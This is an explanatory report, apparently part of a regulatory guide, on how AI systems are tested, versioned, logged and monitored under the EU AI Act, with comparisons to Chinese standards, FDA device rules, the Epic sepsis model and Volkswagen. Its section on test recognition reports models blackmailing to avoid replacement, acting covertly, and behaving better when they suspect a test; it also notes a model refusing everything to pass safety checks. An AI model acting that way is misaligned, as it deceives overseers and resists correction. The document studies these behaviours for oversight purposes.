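The AI Act leaves the choice of threshold to the provider, whereas China has published numbers in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025). This standard, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is mainly meant for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their official filing and registration. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, not a mandatory one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation in 2026, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

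The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, various kinds of discrimination, breaches of privacy, and serious factual errors in services such as medical information. An appendix describes how to test for them.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
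| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, checked by people, and 10% of all data checked by software | At least 96% acceptable in the human check and 98% in the software check |

The 90% figure is in the standard's main text. The sample sizes and refusal rates are in the appendix, labelled "for reference", so a provider could perhaps defend a different method.

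The questions a model should answer are a sensible addition, because a model that refused everything would produce no harmful content and would pass a test that measured only safety. These questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, religion, gender and health, which a cautious developer might be tempted to block entirely.

#### What a pass supports

A model that gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions exactly meets a 90% pass requirement. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from roughly 88% to 92%, and a model with a true rate slightly below 90% is about as likely to get this score as one slightly above. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is over 90% would require about 917 acceptable answers.

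A model whose true rate is 89% has roughly a one-in-six chance of scoring 900 or more on a random set of 1,000 questions. If its provider tried four fresh sets and kept the best score, the chance would rise to about half. Having to pass both the human and software checks makes a lucky pass less likely, but an examiner would still need the record of every run.

The refusal test uses fewer questions, so its result is less precise. A model that refuses 285 of the 300 questions passes with exactly 95%, and the confidence interval runs from roughly 92% to 97%.

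The intervals also assume a random sample of all the questions users might ask. In practice, the assessor writes a bank of questions and draws the sample from it. If the bank has 2,000 questions and the assessor uses half of them, the interval for the whole bank is fairly narrow, from about 89% to 91%. But the result is weak evidence of how the system would answer questions outside the bank.

An overall pass rate can hide a serious weakness. A bank of 2,000 questions needs at least 50 for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14, and the assessor can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. If a risk has only 50 questions, about 25 of them will appear in a sample of 1,000. A model could give unacceptable answers to every question about four of those risks, such as age, gender, health and regional discrimination, and still pass with 900 acceptable answers. An authority that received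 the score for each risk would see this.

The 90% figure doesn't mean that users see a harmful answer one time in ten, because the test questions deliberately concern risky subjects, which most users rarely raise. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing. Filters in the finished service may catch many of the bad answers, but the figure doesn't show how many.

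The main benefit of fixed numbers for a regulator is that an official can compare two providers' results without having to decide whether each chose a reasonable sample. The drawback is that providers know exactly what to aim for. The standard requires monthly updates to the question banks, which makes it harder to train a model to memorise the answers. It also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. An examiner should ask whether any of those questions also appeared in the final assessment.

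### Whether the test measures the right thing

A large, random, carefully recorded test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice exam on medical law may be an excellent test of legal knowledge but a very poor test of whether a chatbot gives patients safe advice.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with a skin-cancer app that its maker advertised as 99.8% accurate. The app looks for melanoma, which is rare. If 200 people in a population of 100,000 had it, a program that told everyone they were healthy would be right 99,800 times, or 99.8% of the time, and would miss every cancer. The app may be much better than that, but the advertised figure isn't enough to show it.

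Two other metrics would be more informative for a doctor. Recall is the share of melanomas that the app finds, which is zero for the program that always answers "healthy". Precision is the share of the app's warnings that are correct. A developer can usually improve one by making the other worse. For example, having the app send more people to a dermatologist usually raises recall and lowers precision. Missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary appointment, but someone has to decide how many unnecessary appointments are worth one earlier diagnosis.

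Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that weighing recall against precision is a value judgement that providers can easily hide in a technical choice. Some popular metrics combine the two in one score, which makes it hard for an outsider to work out how much weight the developer gave to each. An examiner should ask for the separate numbers.

The right threshold also depends on how people will use the system. If the skin-cancer app replaces a specialist's check-up, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would expect it to do better than the specialist. If it only gives a family doctor a second opinion, a lower threshold may be enough. They doubt that the European standard on accuracy will settle such questions, because standards committees usually avoid them and acceptable error varies so much between uses.

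#### What reviews of AI benchmarks have found

Many providers will rely partly on public benchmarks, which are cheaper than writing new tests. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues examined 445 language model benchmarks with 29 expert reviewers. They found that many benchmarks aim to measure loosely defined qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or chance in the choice of questions.

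The gaps in documentation are just as wide. Reuel and colleagues checked how much of the information in their reporting framework was available for each benchmark, including what it measures and how its makers built it. For the median benchmark, 10.7% of the information was available. A provider that cites a benchmark score in its technical file may be unable to explain why the benchmark suits its product, because the benchmark's makers never published the necessary details.

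Contamination also threatens validity. If a model's training data included the test questions, a high score may reflect only memorisation. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started an evaluation programme that withholds its test data from developers, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

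Average accuracy can also be an inadequate measure for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs told NIST that accuracy was necessary but insufficient. For example, two agents might each complete 80% of a company's refund requests correctly, but one always fails on requests in foreign currencies and the other fails at random. The company can send foreign-currency requests to a person, but it can't predict which requests the second agent will get wrong. A record that gives only average accuracy would not show this difference.

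The International Network warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives good debt advice might instead measure whether each answer contains a helpline number, because a simple program can check for that. The Network's guidance recommends that evaluators explain how each task and metric relates to what they want to measure. An examiner who can't find such an explanation in the technical file could ask a debt adviser to read 50 of the answers that passed.

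### When the provider chose the threshold after seeing the results

Suppose the CV tool had done worse, and a career break had pushed 26 of 1,000 applicants below the cut-off. The technical file gives the limit as 3%, so the tool passes. But the engineers originally discussed a limit of 2%, and the 3% figure first appears in a document from the day after the test. An examiner would want answers to these questions:

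- When did someone first write down the limit, and what shows the date?
- What earlier limits did the team consider, and why did it drop them?
- Who approved the new limit, and had they seen the results?
- How many versions of the tool, sets of CVs and metrics did the team try, and where are the other results?
- Why is 3% acceptable for applicants, for reasons that would apply equally if the result had been 1% or 5%?
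- Does the tool pass again on CVs the team has never used?

The number of metrics a provider tries matters because, with enough of them, at least one will probably look good. If each of 20 unrelated metrics has a 5% chance of showing a good result by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A technical file containing only that result would be accurate but very misleading.

A late change to a metric or threshold isn't always dishonest. Article 9 also requires testing to help the provider find the best ways of reducing risk, and engineers often don't know what a sensible threshold is until they have seen the system work. They may also discover that their first metric missed the real problem. The usual solution is to explore with one set of data, write down the metric and threshold, and then run the final test on data that nobody has used. The provider can then revise both several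 times during development and still have set the threshold before the final test.

The Act doesn't require providers to submit their thresholds to anyone before testing. A provider's own files may therefore be the only proof of when it chose them, and staff can change the date on a document. A test plan emailed to an outside laboratory before the test is better evidence. Researchers in medicine and psychology often go further and preregister their studies by depositing the plan in a public register before they collect data. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in their framework for reporting AI evaluations.

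If the provider can't show that it set the limit before the test, the test doesn't meet the wording of Article 9, but the authority can still use the measurement. The tool pushed 26 of 1,000 applicants below the cut-off regardless of the limit, and the authority can decide for itself whether that is acceptable. If the provider also chose the metric after the test, the figure may be the most favourable of many, and the provider should run a new test. This might take a few days for a CV tool, but the maker of a skin-cancer app might need months to find enough new patients.

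## Whether the tested system is the system in use

Software can change within a few days. By the time the maker of the CV tool finishes a new test, its engineers may have released another version, or the supplier may have replaced the underlying language model. The test report would then accurately describe a product that is no longer in use. Even if the software stays the same, an employer or a hospital may use it on people unlike those in the test. A system can also behave better in a test than in actual use.

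### Substantial modification

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) points out that a substantial modification under the AI Act makes the product a new system that needs a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) limits these modifications to unplanned changes that affect compliance or the intended purpose.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The provider corrects a spelling mistake on the results page | No, because compliance stays the same |
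| The provider retrains the tool every month, within limits set out in the original technical file | No, because the provider planned it and assessed it in advance |
| The supplier replaces the language model, and the file did not provide for this | Probably, if scores for any group could change |
| The provider starts selling the tool for choosing whom to promote | Yes, because the intended purpose is different |

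The third row causes the most trouble. Article 3(23) covers a change that affects compliance, but recital 128 covers one that "may affect" it, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. The difference matters because a provider usually can't know whether a new model affects compliance until it has tested it. If the narrower wording applies, a provider could skip the tests and say it has no evidence of any effect. The recital's wording makes more sense, but recitals only guide interpretation.

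The provider makes this decision first, and under internal control it doesn't have to tell anyone. An examiner should therefore ask for the reasoning behind each release that the provider treated as minor, and for regression tests, which repeat the old tests on the new version. The provider can easily defend its decision if it repeated the career-break test after the supplier's update and got nearly the same figure. If it only recorded "no impact expected", the 1.1% in its file was measured on the old model.

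These duties start with the high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028, but the definition of substantial modification also affects systems already on the market by then. Those systems lose their exemption if their design changes in a way that Recital 177 of the Act treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so their providers will have a strong reason to classify every update as minor.

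### When a changing system is still the same one

Ferrario describes a hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients than the system's training data contained. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds rules to reduce unfairness to older people and changes how the system explains its results. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Overall accuracy stays stable, but doctors find the new explanations useless, and many consider the system a different one. The provider, which has licensed the system to twelve institutions, insists that it is the same.

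To settle such disputes, Ferrario borrows a theory from the philosophy of artefacts. On his account, an AI system remains the same over time if its function, the requirements it has to meet in its setting, and how well it meets them overall all stay the same. The triage system still sorts patients, but the new fairness rules changed its requirements. Unless the provider had planned for this change, it is no longer the same system, even if its accuracy is stable.

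This is a useful way to organise an argument, because it makes the provider say which requirement changed and by how much. It is harder to use as a test, because any system's performance varies a little from month to month and somebody has to decide how large a difference matters. Ferrario would also combine many requirements into one overall level, which could hide a real loss. If the system got worse for patients over 80 and faster for everyone else, the overall level might not change.

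The hospital's changes could also make it responsible for the system. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties for it, so the change records need to show who made each change as well as what it was. Without such records, the provider and the hospital could each blame the other for the useless explanations.

Ferrario also asks when two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. If an authority finds a fault in one hospital's copy, it needs to know whether the finding applies to other hospitals' copies. The Act has no general test for this. EU medical-device law lets a maker use clinical data from another device if the two are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent, but that test applies to whole devices, and there is no comparable test for recruitment or border-control software. An authority will probably have to ask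 how each copy differs, then repeat a few tests on the copies where the differences could matter.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

American device law lets a maker get some changes to its device authorised in advance. A maker normally needs a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress created an exception in 2022. The maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission.

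The FDA issued the current edition of its guidance in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that it covers each of the main routes to market. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that ignores it has to persuade the agency some other way. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous edition, describes three parts, which the 2025 edition keeps:

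1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It states how often it expects to make them, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every customer will get the same change or each hospital its own.
2. **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect new data and keep test data away from training, which parts of the model it may retrain, and what would trigger retraining. It sets the metrics, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It also explains how it will install the update, tell users and monitor the results.
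3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how its tests will keep the risks under control.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that helps primary-care staff assess skin lesions. The maker tested it with one camera and has an authorised plan to extend it to phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker then tests two smartphones that meet the specification and finds that the software performs as well on them as it did with the original camera. The maker can release the update that adds these phones without a new submission, as long as it updates the labelling and keeps a record.

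The same maker would need a new submission to use images from a heat-sensing camera, because the plan doesn't include one. It would also need one for a version that patients use themselves, since a patient without medical training could misread the result in ways the plan doesn't address.

A change listed in the plan can also need a new submission if the maker doesn't follow the agreed method. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a group of patients named in its plan, but has to test it against a reference standard other than the agreed one. (The reference standard is the set of answers treated as correct.) The FDA would require a new submission for this change.

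#### Small steps and stored evidence

The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the previous version and the original. If a maker compared each version only with the previous one and allowed performance to fall by one percentage point each time, ten updates could each pass while performance fell by ten points in total. A comparison with the original would show the total loss.

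If a change fails its test and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under American law, and the FDA can ask a court to order its seizure.

Under the plan, the maker has to produce the same test results that it would otherwise have submitted, but it keeps them in its own quality system. Because the FDA approved the method beforehand, it sees the results only if it inspects or asks for them. When the maker later applies for some other change, the FDA expects a summary of the updates and doesn't intend to judge them again. Makers must keep the records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after release.

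Most makers have not used this option. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring without surgery, has already changed under its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data the maker had not used for retraining. The maker also had to check that the new version was not worse for particular groups of patients.

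The AI Act's exception for planned changes works in a similar way, and Annex IV requires the technical file to describe those changes. But for most Annex III systems, no outsider approves the plan. A provider under internal control could write a very broad plan, assess it itself and treat almost any later change as foreseen. An authority could still object that the provider never properly assessed such changes. The FDA's standard of a few specific, testable changes would be sensible to borrow.

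### Tying a result to a version

A version number is only a label, and staff can put the same label on two different files. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is much harder to misuse. A laboratory could tie its results to the software like this:

1. The laboratory collects the exact files it is testing, including the model's parameters, the code, the filters and the settings.
2. It runs them through a standard function such as SHA-256, which turns any amount of data into a string of 64 characters. Changing one digit anywhere in the files produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another set of files with the same one.
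3. It writes the fingerprint in the test report and signs the report digitally with a key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the report and whether anyone has altered it since.
4. An independent time-stamping service signs the fingerprint of the report together with the date.
5. An inspector later takes the fingerprint of the software in use and compares the two.

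A model's fingerprint doesn't reveal its parameters, so a provider could deposit it with an authority without giving away trade secrets. The provider could use the same method to get a time stamp on its test plan before the test, which would prove that it did not set the thresholds afterwards.

Some regulators can already check whether the software in use is the version that was approved. Gambling authorities record digital fingerprints of approved slot-machine software, so an inspector can check whether a machine on the casino floor is running it. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates for vehicles, requires manufacturers to keep data that can be used to verify each software version that affects an approved system. The AI Act requires the technical file to identify the version but doesn't require a fingerprint.

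A match proves that two sets of files are identical. It doesn't show that the test was any good or that the laboratory's report is true, since a laboratory can sign a false report. A mismatch is also limited evidence, because engineers can change a file without noticeably changing the system's behaviour. If there is a mismatch, the examiner should ask for the regression tests.

The fingerprint covers only the files used to compute it. Two copies of a chatbot can share the same model and behave very differently because one has different hidden instructions, a weaker filter or access to different documents. If the fingerprint covers only the model, the provider can change all of these and the fingerprint will still match.

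The largest gap concerns software that runs on the provider's own servers, because customers never see the files. A provider could show inspectors the approved model and run a different one for customers, much as PIP did with the silicone in its breast implants, and the approved model's fingerprint and signature would still be valid. Remote attestation, in which a processor measures the software it loads and signs the result, would help close this gap. Only some processors support it, and the inspector would have to trust the processor's maker and check that customers' requests really go to that machine. Inspectors can also test the system through an ordinary customer account, which is a cruder method but examines the system that customers use.

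### The Epic Sepsis Model

Two hospitals can run identical copies of a model and get very different results. The best-known example is a model from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it although it had no FDA clearance. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

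Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They used records from December 2018 to October 2019, covering 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. They compared the scores the model produced before sepsis began with what then happened to each patient.

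The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A model that scores patients at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

At the alert level examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, and only about one alert in eight concerned a patient who developed sepsis.

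Much of the difference came from what each side counted as sepsis and when. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful for patients. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, so the codes are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. The first version of Epic's tool also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so a score that rises after the order gives that doctor little new information.

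*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so Michigan was not simply an unlucky choice. An examiner who saw only the best result would have thought Epic's figures held up well.

#### The second version

The 2021 figures no longer apply to hospitals that have switched to version 2, which Epic released in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital, whereas the second trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis.

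*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tracks version 2 of the model at four American health systems from the day each one switched it on. The study covered 227,091 encounters between 2023 and 2025, with version 1 running silently for comparison.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
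| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, so this time its figures were close to what outsiders found. Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four health systems. The update probably improved the product a great deal, and anyone who cites the 2021 study against version 2 is judging the wrong version. But Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, so the old evidence remains relevant for them.

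A hospital can't tell from the AUC what score should trigger an alert. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory caught the same share with a threshold of 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more patients.

The share of warnings that are right also depends on how common sepsis is, even if the model's error rates stay the same. At the Oregon site, the model caught 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged about 12% of the other patients. Among 1,000 patients there, 64 would have sepsis. The model would flag 38 of them and 112 of the others, so about 25% of its warnings would be right. With the same error rates at MetroHealth, where 18 in 1,000 patients had sepsis, it would flag 11 of them and 118 of the others. Only about 8% of its warnings would be right, so nurses would have much more reason to ignore them.

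The study doesn't show how version 2 would perform without local adjustment, because all four health systems adjusted the model to their own patients before using it. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because early scores were unreliable. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. An examiner who reads only the AUC would not know that the model had no reliable score for these patients.

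### AI devices after clearance

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, most through the easier route for moderate-risk products. The agency judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. It has much less systematic evidence of how these devices perform once authorised. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure their performance in real use, and Congress has since told it to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee it.

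Recalls give partial evidence of how devices perform in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had 182 recalls between them, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. Recalls this early suggest that better testing before sale might have caught some of the faults.

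But the other 890 devices did not necessarily work well. A company recalls a device after somebody notices a fault, and a hospital that never compares the software's answers with patients' later diagnoses may not find one. The four-site sepsis study required several research teams and the hospitals' own records, and few products are studied that closely. An authority that wants to know whether a test result holds in a new setting will usually have to ask the hospital for local results or rely on the provider's monitoring after sale.

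### Volkswagen and the move to road tests

Sepsis software works the same way whether or not researchers later study its scores, but Volkswagen built diesel cars that behaved differently when tested. For years, regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The published sequence let them compare cars, but it also made a test easy to recognise. Volkswagen's software checked signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, and it controlled emissions fully when these matched a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

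In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation, published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed in the laboratory. The third car, from another maker, generally stayed within the limit. This showed that a diesel car could comply on the road, and it made faulty measuring equipment a less likely explanation for the high Volkswagen readings.

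Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested repaired cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its diesels for the following year. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used to cheat.

EU law had banned such "defeat devices" since 2007, but the approval test gave authorities little chance of finding one. The Commission had been working on a road test since 2011, because its researchers had found that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The scandal gave governments a strong reason to finish that work. New types of car have had to pass a road test since September 2017. A driver takes the car, with measuring equipment attached, on a trip of 90 to 120 minutes through a town, along country roads and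 onto a motorway. Traffic, hills and weather make every trip slightly different.

In road tests, diesel cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides (168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80), partly because portable equipment is less precise. Later rules reduced the multiple to 1.43 and then to 1.1. Manufacturers also had to start telling approval authorities about software that changes how the emission controls work, and justifying it.

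The EU kept the laboratory test, which is still better for comparing cars because every car follows the same driving sequence. The road test checks whether the laboratory result holds on the road. A valid trip must stay within set ranges of temperature and altitude, so the test could miss a car that pollutes more outside them. Since 2020, EU rules have also required authorities to check cars already on the market, which makes it riskier to build a car that performs well only in its approval tests.

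### When models recognise a test

An AI provider could write software that detects a test, as Volkswagen did. The AI Act has no separate ban on defeat devices, but a provider that hid such a feature would have a false technical file. Language models raise a newer problem because they can respond differently to a test even if nobody designed them to. Their training data includes many descriptions of AI tests, and artificial tests are often easy to recognise.

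Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 conversations from 61 sources and asked whether each was a test or real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for random guessing. However, the researchers asked the question directly, and a model that can answer it may not use that information in its ordinary work.

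Developers have looked for signs that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the system card (safety report) released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated testing tool, and that it generally behaved unusually well after such a remark. Counting remarks may understate the problem, because a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them.

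The difference in behaviour can be large. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models in fictional companies where they could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. These figures don't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour. An unusual turn early in a run might lead the model both to believe the situation is real and to use blackmail.

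In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, examined whether recognising a test causes a model to behave better. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model often reasoned about being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model acted covertly less often if it was aware of a test and more often if it was not. So some of the improvement probably came from recognising tests, although the experiment does not show how much would disappear in ordinary use.

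#### How much it distorts the results

Developers can point to evidence that test recognition distorts results only to a limited extent. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they associated with recognising a test. Misbehaviour increased in some of the tests, but Anthropic still judged the model better behaved than its predecessors. If Anthropic is right, the model's good results mostly reflect real improvement. But the experiment depends on the researchers having found the right signals, and outsiders can't repeat it without access to the model's internals.

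Apollo was more cautious about a later model. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Apollo saw so many signs of test recognition in an early version that it did not think its tests could provide much evidence either way without substantial further work. This is a more serious problem for a regulator than a bad score, which it can act on. If the testers say that a good result would mean little, a provider should not present the absence of failures as proof of safety.

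Whether a model recognises a test matters most when the model is able to behave well and the question is whether it will, as with deception, dangerous requests or getting round its operator's controls. It matters less when the model lacks the ability being tested. A model that can't read Polish CVs will probably fail whether or not the CVs look like a test. Recognition can also make a model behave worse in a test than in real use. For example, it might take a harmful action in a scenario that looks like a game but refuse the same action in real use.

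An examiner could ask the provider how often its model remarked on being tested, and ask for results with and without those runs. Excluding them isn't enough, because the model may have recognised other tests without saying so, and the remaining runs may differ in other ways. Comparing the model's behaviour in artificial and realistic tests would give better evidence, particularly if the provider planned the comparison before seeing the results.

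OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes a test close to real use, in which a new model writes the next reply in past user conversations that have had identifying details removed. The models mentioned being tested less often than they did in purpose-built tests. The method works best for problems that already occur in ordinary conversations. It is less suitable for rare emergencies, or for agents that act on live systems, because an action such as a bank transfer is harder to replay than a chat. The developer also holds the conversations, so an authority repeating the test would need either that data or its own way of observing the product in use.

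## Logs, incident reports and defect investigations

Once a product is in use, an authority can learn how it behaves from its logs, the reports its provider must file, and people who see it malfunction. For AI systems in the EU, most of the legal duties that would produce these records do not apply yet. American vehicle regulators have relied on such records for decades and have collected crash reports about driving software since 2021.

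### What a log has to contain

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in daily use. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record.

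Suppose the CV tool from earlier sections gives an applicant 54 points, six below the cut-off, and she complains that it marked her down for a career break. Punzi and colleagues divide the work of such a tool into five stages: extracting information from the CV, converting it into numbers, scoring, shortlisting, and the recruiter's final decision. If the log contains only the score, an investigator can't tell which stage went wrong. To reconstruct the decision, the investigator would need:

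- The time, and an identifier that links every entry about this application.
- The versions of the software, model and prompt, and the cut-off in force that day. This is an easy gap to overlook, because a supplier can update its model without changing the name.
- The CV as the applicant sent it, and the text the model received. Comparing the two would show whether the software really deleted the employment dates, as the technical file claims.
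- The model's original output, and anything the software did to it afterwards.
- What the recruiter saw and did. If the tool hides everyone below 60, the log should show that nobody looked at this applicant.
- Errors, such as a page the software couldn't read and treated as blank.

Even a complete log won't explain why the model scored the CV 54. But an engineer can use it to rerun the CV without the career break on the same version of the model and compare the scores, as long as the provider has kept that version.

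The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as the stadium software that looks for banned fans. These logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. Because the list covers only inputs that produced a match, an authority could use a minimal log to study false alarms but not to find banned fans the software missed.

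#### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

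Six months is much shorter than the ten years for which a provider must keep the technical file. An applicant rejected in January may learn only in September that other parents had the same experience. An authority might successfully argue that six months was too short for a recruitment tool, but the logs would already have been deleted.

The 2026 Regulation lets the AI Office order companies to retain data and documents for the systems it supervises. The Regulation presents this as an addition to the powers of an ordinary market surveillance authority. A national authority may therefore be unable to order retention, and should ask for a copy of the logs as soon as it receives a complaint.

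The words "under their control" leave another gap. If the CV tool sends each CV to a model on another company's servers, that company may hold the only full record of what the model received. It is neither the provider nor the deployer of the tool, so neither duty seems to cover it. The tool's provider would have to secure those records in its written agreement with that company.

Companies may also have logs that they can't find. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-market companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems concerned, or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. An inspector could check this by asking for the records of one specific past decision.

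### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime (full text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 72 AI Act*). The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. Police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data.

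The provider describes its method in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical file. For the CV tool, the provider might plan to compare each month how many applicants in each occupation fall below the cut-off. A sudden rise among nurses could mean that the supplier has changed the model or that a hospital has started using a new application form.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans, with a list of elements to include, by 2 February 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council replaced this requirement with a duty to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. They wanted to give providers more freedom to adapt the plan to their organisation.

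That is a reasonable aim, since a hospital triage system and an exam grader fail in different ways. But a binding list would have let an authority reject a plan just for missing an element. Now an authority will have to show that the plan is inadequate for that system. A provider that counts only complaints sent through a form on its website may argue that this was proportionate. The guidance is also due only three months before the first high-risk rules start, and many providers will have written their plans by then.

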